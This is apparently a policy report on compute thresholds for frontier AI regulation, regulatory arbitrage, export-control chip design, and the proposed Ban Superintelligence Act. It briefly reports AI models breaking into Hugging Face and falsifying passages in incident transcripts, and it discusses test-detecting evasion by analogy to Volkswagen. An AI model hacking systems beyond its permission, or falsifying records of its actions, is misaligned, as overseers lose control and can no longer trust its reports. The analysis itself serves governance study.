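Better algorithms can bring a model below a threshold, and so exempt it from required safeguards, without anyone intending it. Developers can also design a model or structure a company to stay outside the law, which is called regulatory arbitrage, or companies can persuade legislators to narrow the law. Updating the threshold can address algorithmic progress, and a better definition can address arbitrage, but neither helps much if legislators keep narrowing the law.

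It is hard for outsiders to tell technical progress from regulatory arbitrage. A developer might distil a large model into a small one to save money or to escape the rules, and the legal result is the same either way.

### Where the definitions leave room

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act. They do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. California's wording is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's original text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the text that replaced it is in New York State Senate (2026).

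| Question | EU guidelines | California | New York, original | New York, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does later training by the same developer count? | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Does the law cover a model distilled from a covered one? | Only if it qualifies itself; the teacher's training compute does not count | Not mentioned | Yes, if the student's compute cost over $5 million | Not mentioned |
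| When does the law cover a company that modifies another's model? | Above one third of the original training compute | When its own computing exceeds 10^26 FLOP | Not specified | As in California |
| Is there a test of company size? | No | $500 million revenue, for the strictest duties | $100 million total compute cost | As in California |
| Does internal use count as release? | Sometimes | No, but some duties apply | Yes, except for developing or evaluating models | As in California |

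If a law counted each stage of training separately, a developer could stay below a 10^26 FLOP threshold by splitting up the training. California's law and New York's amended law prevent this by counting all stages together. The Commission likewise treats everything a provider does after the main pretraining run as work on the same model.

Deciding what else to count is harder. The EU guidelines ask providers to include all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training samples and keeps ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute used for failed experiments, publicly accessible synthetic data, and training a teacher model.

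Suppose a teacher model with a trillion weights generates 5 trillion tokens of private text to train a student model with 70 billion weights. Generating the text takes 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^25 FLOP, and training the student takes another 2.1 × 10^24. The total of 1.2 × 10^25 is above the European threshold. If the text were public, only the 2.1 × 10^24 would count, and the student would be well below the threshold. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text.

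### The one-third rule for modified models

Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the rule applies only to these downstream companies, not to the original provider. A company that exceeds this threshold has duties only for its modification.

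If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff for a modification is a third of that, or 10^25 FLOP. If the company modifying the model cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, and the original is classified as posing systemic risk, the cutoff is a third of the EU threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modification of this model using 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore fall under the rule only if the company could not find out or estimate the original's compute.

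The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. But compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Training a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of the original compute. The rule also compares each modification with the original separately. If three unrelated companies each add 30% of the original compute, none crosses the threshold, although together they have nearly doubled the training compute.

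The one-third figure is only an indicator. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the European Commission has some room to act against a small but dangerous change. It does not seem to expect to do so often, since its *General FAQ* says that companies become providers through modification "only in exceptional circumstances".

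California's law covers a developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 FLOP on a model. On a plain reading, a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model using far less compute is outside the law. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected that the California and New York bills ignored smaller developers and the ways downstream companies could make a model less safe.

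### Company structure and internal use

California's revenue test counts the combined revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A large company therefore cannot avoid the test by moving its models to a subsidiary without revenue. But a laboratory that raises $5 billion from minority investors and sells nothing would not be a large developer, even if it trained the most capable model in the world. New York's original test of $100 million in compute spending would probably have covered this laboratory.

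New York's original text said that anyone who acquired all the intellectual property rights in a frontier model took on the developer's duties. The amended definitions have no such clause and cover only those who train a frontier model, so a buyer that does not train one may fall outside them.

A developer can also keep a model inside the company. California and New York require a release report only when outsiders get access, but large developers must still describe in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use. They must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of those risks.

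The EU's duties depend on placing a model on the market, but Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies should not assume internal models are exempt. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. It is less clear whether this covers a model that a developer uses only to help build its next one.

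### The chips that Nvidia designed for China

The clearest documented case of designing a product to fit a technical threshold comes from export controls on AI chips. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, began requiring a licence to sell certain chips to China. The main rule applied to a chip only if it met two conditions:

- Its processing performance was at least 4,800. BIS calculated this by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation.
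- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. In November 2022, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, which had the same processing performance but a link of 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the same kind of change to its faster H100 and sold that version as the H800.

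| Chip | Processing performance | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence needed under 2022 rule | Licence needed under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The H800's processing performance was more than three times the controls' threshold, and the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. The H800's slower link to other chips made it harder to use many of them together, but engineers could partly work around that.

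In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed from the metric and controlled any chip with a score of 4,800 or more. It also added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area, to stop companies from selling several smaller chips instead. For chips of moderate density, a lower tier of controls began at a score of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, or 1.3% below that line. The H20 had faster memory than the H100, which helped it run models after training, and the new metric did not measure memory. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a licence too, though it relented that summer.

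Nvidia broke no rule with these designs, and BIS had published the exact figures that a chip had to stay below. The 2022 rule was especially easy to comply with because it restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could reduce whichever feature its customers would miss least.

Training compute is even easier to adjust than a chip, since a developer can stop a run early. But developers have much less to gain than Nvidia did from staying below a threshold. Nvidia said that 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue had come from China and other affected countries, where it could not sell the controlled chips without a licence. A developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP in California can still sell its model everywhere and mainly has to publish and report more. If avoiding those duties saved $5 million a year but the weaker model brought in $50 million less, the developer would lose money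 by staying below the threshold.

Developers would have much more reason to avoid a compute threshold if it triggered duties as strict as the one in New York's original law, which banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators who attach such heavy duties to a threshold should therefore expect more avoidance than the present laws cause.

### Clustering below a line

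If companies avoid a threshold, an unusual number of them should be just below it. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found this pattern in France, where many labour laws apply to firms with 50 or more employees. Their data from 1995 to 2007 showed a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. They estimated that the laws' cost to firms was equivalent to a 2.3% increase in the cost of labour. Even a modest burden can therefore cause visible clustering when it begins at a single number.

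Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared firms' own tax declarations with other administrative records and found a much weaker bulge in the other records. This suggests that many firms under-reported their staff instead of staying small.

Under-reporting is a concern for compute thresholds too, because regulators depend on developers' own figures. Ansari adds that regulators cannot independently check whether developers have avoided a threshold through distillation, fine-tuning or training spread across several reporting boundaries. The EU guidelines also accept estimates that are off by up to 30%, so a provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

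Nobody appears to have documented AI models clustering just below a compute threshold. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 Claude models is not evidence of clustering, because it does not show whether the models were just below the threshold. A company trying to evade a threshold would also be unlikely to publicise that its models fell below it and ask for a lower one.

Clustering just below the threshold would also be hard to detect. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of four, as Nesov's may have been for Claude Opus 4. With errors that large in either direction, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP might be estimated at anywhere between 2.3 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^26. Estimates for a group of models just below the threshold would therefore fall on both sides of it. The Commission has better information about models above its threshold, because their providers must report compute to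 two significant figures, but providers don't have to send such a notification for models that stay below it.

### How legislators narrowed the definitions

California's SB 53 covered fewer developers when the governor signed it in September 2025 than it had in July. At first, it defined a large developer as anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September, the threshold was $500 million, which the committee listed among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". A developer with $300 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold would therefore no longer have to publish a framework.

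Another change made in September 2025 bears on whether the law covered the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The July 2025 text required a large developer to report critical safety incidents involving any of its foundation models, whatever their compute, and a loss of control that caused financial damage could qualify. The final law added a compute threshold and dropped financial damage from the test for loss of control. If the threshold kept the break-in outside the law, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish argues, legislators had created that gap less than a year earlier, and algorithmic progress then widened it.

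The September amendments also made the definition harder to update. The July text let the state's Attorney General revise the definition of a large developer by regulation, although extending it to developers significantly behind the frontier would have required a new law. Under the final text, the Department of Technology instead makes yearly recommendations to the legislature.

New York changed its definitions before they took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original law on 19 December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Her stated objection was about vagueness, not changing technology. She said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

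Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions of New York's law. Removing distilled models narrowed the law, but removing the $100 million floor on compute cost widened the definition of a frontier model, because a model above 10^26 FLOP now counts regardless of its training cost. One weakness of the floor was that it counted only spending on the final training run.

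Coverage of distilled models had been one of the main differences between California's and New York's bills. When both were awaiting signature in 2025, San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* described New York's as broader and as including derived models.

Narrowing a law can be reasonable. A higher revenue threshold spares young companies, and matching definitions mean developers don't have to work out two sets of rules. But the choice of $500 million over $100 million did not result from any change in the models, so better technical forecasting would not have prevented it.

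The EU faces pressure to raise its threshold. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, with tens of models about to pass the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would ease obligations for providers of many models that are no longer exceptional. It would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from any Claude model between the current threshold and 10^26, including those that pushed the frontier.

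### Remedies and their limits

Counting compute cumulatively stops developers from avoiding a threshold by splitting up training, but it doesn't address distillation unless the law also counts the teacher model's compute. New York's original clause did this indirectly, by covering student models that cost more than $5 million to train. A clause like this covers capable students that a compute threshold misses, but also many harmless ones. It is hard to enforce when a company has trained its student on another company's outputs without disclosing it.

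A rebuttable presumption allows legislators to set a lower threshold, because developers of harmless models can contest it. The Commission has made the presumption fairly hard to rebut. The provider bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission considers the case, and it cannot rebut the presumption by promising safeguards. But "high-impact capabilities" means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise. The provider of a model that was dangerous in 2026 might therefore argue in 2028 that the model no longer qualifies, even though it has not changed.

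Developers lose much of the benefit of staying just below a threshold if a regulator can designate individual models. The Commission can designate a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and the provider must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment. To use this power, the Commission has to know that the model exists and what it can do. The AI Act helps by requiring most providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that the Commission can request. Under the guidelines, models generally count as general-purpose from 10^23 FLOP upwards. However, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation requirement.

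Tax law uses general anti-avoidance clauses, which let authorities disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to escape the tax. New York's AI law has a narrow version of this. It defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so companies that divided a training run between them might count as one developer. SB 53's own definitions don't include that phrase.

A clause that depends on purpose suits safety law less well than tax law. Suppose two companies distil equally dangerous models, one to save money and the other to escape the law. The clause would cover only the second company, and only if the regulator could prove its motive. Designation would cover both, because it depends on what the models can do. Both remedies make the law somewhat less predictable for developers, since a company that has counted its operations correctly can no longer be sure that the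 law does not apply.

Companies can also get around open-ended duties, especially when they write their own standards. Under SB 53, large developers set their own risk thresholds and explain in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new release report. A developer could therefore avoid some reports by defining "substantial change" narrowly. This can be harder to spot than Nvidia's avoidance, because BIS could compare every chip with the same published figures, whereas two developers with different standards may both appear to comply.

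## What do fixed rules offer that goals do not?

Under a law like SB 53, each developer writes its own framework, so two developers can take the same risk and only one of them will have broken its framework. Supporters of fixed rules want the government to hold both to the same standard. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that companies' own promises are not enough because, over the past two years, all three leading developers have retreated from safety commitments or found ways around them, with no outside standard to stop them. ARI wants Congress to pass a "rules-based and enforceable" framework. It thinks principles are a necessary start but seldom make useful legislative text.

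### Knowing the law before training starts

A developer commits much of its money before it has a model to test, so it wants to know early whether a law applies and what the law will require. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. Case-by-case decisions like these give the next developer little to plan around, whereas a published numerical threshold lets it plan a training run to fall above or below that threshold.

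California wrote this concern into SB 53. The California Department of Technology reproduces the statute's three criteria for a good definition, which are early notice, simplicity and outside verification.

The $500 million revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a company knows soon after 1 January whether it has crossed the threshold. Outsiders can verify the figure if the company publishes accounts or the state can demand them. Training compute gives nearly as much early notice but is harder to verify, since regulators rely on developers' own figures. A score on a named test is simple to read, but nobody has it until the model exists.

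None of the three criteria is about danger. Accuracy is a separate aim. Under the statute, the definitions should reflect technological developments and cover models that are actually at the frontier. This aim conflicts with the three criteria, since "any model that could cause a catastrophe" would be a perfectly accurate definition but would fail all three.

Knowing in advance what the law requires matters more as penalties get heavier. A company can absorb a modest fine for misjudging an open-ended duty, but prison is a much heavier penalty, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to tell what it forbids. A legislature that wants severe penalties therefore needs to define offences fairly precisely.

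### Proving a breach and resisting pressure

A bright-line rule is also easier to enforce, which makes its penalties more effective. Suppose a state can prove 90% of the missed filing deadlines it investigates but only 30% of the breaches of a duty to keep risks acceptable. If the fine is $1 million, New York's maximum for a first violation, a company under investigation can expect to pay $900,000 on average if it missed a deadline and $300,000 if it breached the duty. The fine for breaching the duty would have to be $3 million to deter equally well. These percentages are invented, but a gap is plausible because a developer can hire experts to argue about what risk is acceptable, and they can do much less to dispute a filing date.

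Equal treatment is a more limited benefit, because a rule's fairness depends on how well its proxy tracks risk. A compute threshold treats two models trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP the same, even if one is much more dangerous, and treats a model just below the line differently from a nearly identical one just above it.

Pressure to compromise on safety is usually greatest just before a release, when the model is finished, a competitor may be about to launch and each week of delay costs revenue. Staff who must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable can talk themselves into small concessions, none of which looks like a breach. Under a fixed rule, they would have to break the law openly or persuade the legislature to change it. Regulators face pressure too, and ARI wants penalties that do not depend on "political whims".

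A fixed rule in a company's own policy lacks this advantage, because the company can change it. Anthropic put less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds in February 2026, after several of its tests stopped being informative. The change may have been a sensible correction, but an outsider would have trouble telling it from backsliding. A legislature can also loosen a rule, as California's did when it raised its proposed revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, but it did so in public, and a committee recorded the reason.

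ARI's evidence supports standards that the government sets and enforces, but it is weaker support for bright-line rules. One of ARI's own conditions is that dangerous models have "adequate safeguards", and somebody has to judge what is adequate. A regulator could prevent much of the backsliding that worries ARI by holding every developer to the same goal-based duty.

### Limits that countries can check

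The case for fixed lines is stronger between countries, because they have no common regulator whose judgement they all accept. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urged governments to agree on international prohibitions, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. A red line is something no developer or government may do with AI, whatever the benefits.

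Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what such an agreement could look like if it limited training compute. The plan draws on a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues:

- Countries prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute.
- They move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres.
- Devices or software on the chips check that nobody uses them for prohibited training.
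- Governments track the production of new chips.
- They restrict research that would make the compute limit less effective.
- Each country lets the others verify all of this.

A goal-based treaty would be much harder to operate than one that limits compute. If China and the United States promised to train only safe models, each would have to show the other its most advanced systems and persuade it that they were safe. To check a compute limit, inspectors mainly need to know where the chips are and what kind of work they are used for.

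The limit applies to training because training is easier to detect than running a model. According to Barnett, a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of a trained model the size of the top open ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no country can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

Cruder restrictions are easier to verify. Telling permitted training from prohibited training requires monitoring, and a government might subvert that monitoring, or its rivals might suspect that it has. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, countries could switch off their AI chips and let foreign inspectors confirm that the chips have no power, but this would also end the economic benefits of running existing models.

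Even a crude treaty has gaps. If a country refuses to open a military data centre to inspectors, it cannot prove that it has no hidden chips, even if it has none. Developers might also learn to spread a large training run across many clusters, each too small to require monitoring.

Algorithmic progress is even harder to deal with. Barnett proposes lowering the limit as training becomes more efficient and restricting research that improves efficiency, partly by tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. But whether a project on cleaning training data "increases general capabilities" is a matter of judgement, so keeping the bright-line limit useful would require a second rule that is not bright-line.

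Barnett proposes comprehensive monitoring for governments that want high assurance that nobody is training a catastrophically dangerous model. It may add little to a system based on legal liability or on companies reporting their safety results.

### When a crude line does less harm

According to the argument from irreversible harm, fixed lines lead to many mistakes, but most of them are the less serious kind. Stopping a harmless model delays its benefits until someone corrects the error, while the release of a dangerous one may be permanent. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

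The expected loss from any decision rule is:

Loss = M × c_M + F × c_F

M is the number of dangerous models the rule lets through, and F is the number of harmless ones it stops. c_M and c_F are the average losses from one error of each kind.

Suppose developers want to release 100 models, ten of them dangerous. A crude fixed rule lets one dangerous model through and stops 40 harmless ones. Case-by-case judgement lets three dangerous models through and stops five harmless ones. Judgement makes far fewer errors overall, eight against 41.

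If each wrongly stopped model costs $100 million, the crude line's 35 extra false alarms cost $3.5 billion. The line also prevents the release of two dangerous models, so it does less harm overall if each such release would cost more than $1.75 billion on average. If the harm in question is a $500 billion catastrophe, that average is exceeded when each dangerous model released has more than a 0.35% chance of causing one.

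The table gives the total loss at three probabilities, and adds two variations.

| Decision rule | Dangerous models released | Harmless models stopped | Loss at 0.1% | Loss at 1% | Loss at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude line | 1 | 40 | $4.5 billion | $9 billion | $29 billion |
| Case-by-case judgement | 3 | 5 | $2 billion | $15.5 billion | $75.5 billion |
| Crude line after it ages | 4 | 40 | $6 billion | $24 billion | $104 billion |
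| Cautious judgement | 1 | 25 | $3 billion | $7.5 billion | $27.5 billion |

All the numbers are hypothetical, but the pattern does not depend much on them. Case-by-case judgement is better when the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, but the new crude line is clearly better at 1% or 5%. People who disagree about bright-line rules may therefore simply disagree about how likely a catastrophe is.

The third row is a problem for anyone who applies this argument to a compute threshold. As algorithms improve, an ageing threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. Once it misses more than case-by-case judgement does, higher stakes count against it. Irreversible harm is therefore a better reason to set a threshold low and keep lowering it than to defend an old one. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below, may already miss more than case-by-case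 judgement would.

Judgement can also be cautious, as the fourth row shows. A regulator could refuse every model whose developer had not shown it to be safe, as a goal-based duty would require if it put the burden of proof on the company. In the example, this stops as many dangerous models as the crude line and fewer harmless ones. Anyone who still prefers the line has to believe that officials would become less cautious when an impatient company brought them a finished product. That is plausible, given how often developers have softened their own commitments, but it depends on how institutions behave, which cannot be determined from the arithmetic.

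False alarms are cheap only if someone can correct them. If a delay costs $10 million a week and an appeal takes ten weeks, the error costs $100 million. Under a permanent ban with no appeal, the cost keeps growing. But an appeal brings back some of the discretion that the fixed rule was meant to remove.

### California's change of direction

California has moved somewhat towards this position since 2025, when a state Assembly analysis described SB 53 as a light-touch law that "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

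The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California, it recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would need verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

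The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more powerful successors. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who works on regulatory design, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

The recommendations may soon become law. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office. Newsom wants Congress to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum.

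These proposals give the state more power, but they are not all bright-line rules. A baseline standard could specify a test or merely require an acceptable level of risk. Authority to order a shutdown is almost the opposite of a fixed rule, because an official decides when a model has become dangerous enough. This authority lets the state act quickly in an emergency that no drafter foresaw, but developers cannot be sure when the state will use it.

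A cap on recursive self-improvement would need a definition of it and a unit to measure it. The governor's office describes the danger as a model that can design its own successor "without human input". If the law used those words, a developer could avoid it by having an employee approve each new design, even if AI did all the other work. Legislators could instead limit the share of research tasks that AI performs, or the compute that AI agents may use on experiments. Compute is easier to count, but better agents would achieve more with the same amount, so the cap would go out of date as a training threshold would.

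### The Ban Act's list of warning signs

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed much firmer limits. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligent AI, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and direct the United States to seek international agreements to the same end. Sanders' office announced the plan on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and the two introduced the bill later that month.

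The bill also contains a conventional compute threshold. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until the new department had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. A threshold for a temporary pause does not have to last long, so its going out of date matters less than it would in a permanent law. But the bill sets no end date for the pause, and if the department is slow to start, the 10^25 threshold could stay in force for years.

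Casar rejects relying on voluntary commitments that reflect each company's own tolerance for risk. He said this "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems, but Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but prefers a more measured approach.

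The most disputed part of the bill is a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, even for use inside a company. Five of the six are below, with evidence about current models.

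| Listed trait | Evidence that current models have it |
|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | The sponsors themselves say that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training |
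| Deceiving humans | Investigators found falsified passages in transcripts from the Hugging Face incident |
| Modifying its own functions | Depends on the meaning; the words could cover an agent that edits its own instructions |

Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies develop today. The sponsors' description of current models supports this. But the sponsors may not see it as a mistake, since they consider the abilities they describe unacceptable and want to pause advanced AI anyway.

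The wording is a more serious problem, because the list is as severe as a bright-line rule but less clear. Most of the traits are matters of degree. A chemistry textbook gives a weapon designer some help, and a poker program that bluffs deceives humans. Reason cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were recently improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Lawyers could argue at length about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, though Reason points out that "automate" has no such qualifier.

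Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and according to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless conduct as well as intentional violations. A developer would have to predict before training whether a model would acquire any of the traits, which is often impossible. The list therefore provides little early notice or simplicity, two of the qualities that make fixed rules attractive.

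A numerical pass mark for each trait would make the list clearer, but a developer would still learn whether a model passed only after training it, and the tests would go out of date.

### Banning an outcome or a feature

The ban on superintelligence itself looks more durable than the list of traits. As Stan describes the bill, the ban covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Neither definition specifies an architecture, a training method or an amount of compute.

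Small differences in wording still matter a great deal. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, had used a broader definition, which covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably meet that definition already. Beating people in most domains is a stricter test, but a court would still have to decide which domains count, and whether a model that is better than people at mathematics but worse at plumbing meets it.

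The Ban Act's main prohibitions differ in how early a developer could tell it was about to break them and in how long they would stay useful.

| What the bill would forbid | Can a developer tell before training? | Can outsiders check? | What would make it go out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with 10^25 operations or more during the pause | Yes | Partly, from chips and power use | Better algorithms |
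| A system that can automate AI research | Often not | Yes, with access to the model | Ordinary products acquiring the ability |
| A system that beats people in most domains or tasks | Often not | Yes, once they agree on the domains | Very little |
| A system able to destroy or disempower humanity | No | Not safely | Almost nothing |
| Public deployment of advanced AI without federal approval | Yes | Yes | A shift from public products to internal use |

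A ban on an outcome goes out of date more slowly than a ban on a feature, because people will object to the disempowerment of humanity however developers build the system responsible. But such a general ban is hard to enforce before the harm occurs. Inspectors cannot let a system try to destroy humanity to find out whether it can, so they have to look for earlier signs, such as skill at hacking or weapon design. The list of precursor traits is an attempt to write those signs into law. If Congress deleted the list, the department would need a similar one to enforce the ban, although it could update its own list without a new statute.

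Bans on particular acts can be durable and easy to check. A rule that no AI system may have authority to launch nuclear weapons does not depend on how the system works, and inspectors could examine the chain of command instead of the model. A rule against publishing the weights of certain models is just as easy to check, though a legislature would have to say which models. Such rules block only the routes to catastrophe that their drafters have thought of, so they cannot replace a broader duty.

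The approval requirement is another act-based rule. Whether a developer has permission to release a model is a plain fact, whatever the model's architecture. But the new department would still have to decide whether to grant permission, relying largely on the developer's evidence about risks that neither of them can measure directly.

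## Can an outcome duty be checked when catastrophic risk cannot be measured?

A goal-based duty keeps the same aim as the technology changes, but this helps only if someone can tell whether a developer has achieved that aim. Regulators can count road deaths or measure chimney emissions, but they cannot estimate the rate of AI catastrophes by counting them, because by the time enough had happened to calculate a rate, society would already have failed to prevent them.

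Because a regulator cannot measure catastrophic risk, it has to rely on something else, such as observable evidence or the developer's own judgement. Asking for evidence such as test scores may turn the duty into a set of proxies that go out of date like those in a fixed rule. Relying on the developer's judgement makes the duty far weaker than its wording suggests, because the regulator is then trusting the developer.

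Critics raised the general problem before anyone applied it to frontier AI. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) warns officials against treating regulation by results as a panacea and urges them to look closely at how they would enforce each alternative. An earlier essay, *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2015), draws the lesson from diesel cars. American law limited the nitrogen oxides a car could emit and left the engine's design to the manufacturer. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, and Volkswagen's software detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

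Researchers exposed the problem by attaching instruments to cars on ordinary roads. An AI regulator with similar suspicions would have no equivalent test, because no instrument can measure the probability that a model will help to cause a mass-casualty attack.

### How many clean trials would be enough?

Testers can still put an upper limit on how often a model fails, even if it never fails in testing. If the model fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

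P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true failure rate were higher, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures this rate would mean in 10 million uses |
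|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.01 |

One failure in the 3 million trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

Three million trials of a model that answers questions are affordable, at $30,000 if each costs one cent. Grading the answers is harder. If an automated grader misses 20% of real failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. If it also wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, staff have 3,000 transcripts to read.

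Developers cannot measure the risk of a catastrophe by counting catastrophes. It would take 30 million years without one to show, from the record alone, that the risk is within Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million a year. Developers therefore have to count something smaller, such as answers that would help with one step in building a weapon, and then argue how those answers relate to a catastrophe.

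### When the trials are not independent

The 3/n formula assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the situations that will arise in use. Test sets often violate this assumption because they contain many similar questions. For example, a set of 30,000 prompts might consist of 300 scenarios, each in 100 wordings. If the model responds the same way to every wording of a scenario, the developer has effectively run 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

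The bound also applies only to the system that was tested. Developers retrain models, rewrite their instructions and connect them to new tools, and any of these changes can alter the failure rate. Strictly, each change resets n to zero. A developer can argue that the earlier trials still count because the new version is similar enough to the old one, but those trials cannot establish that similarity.

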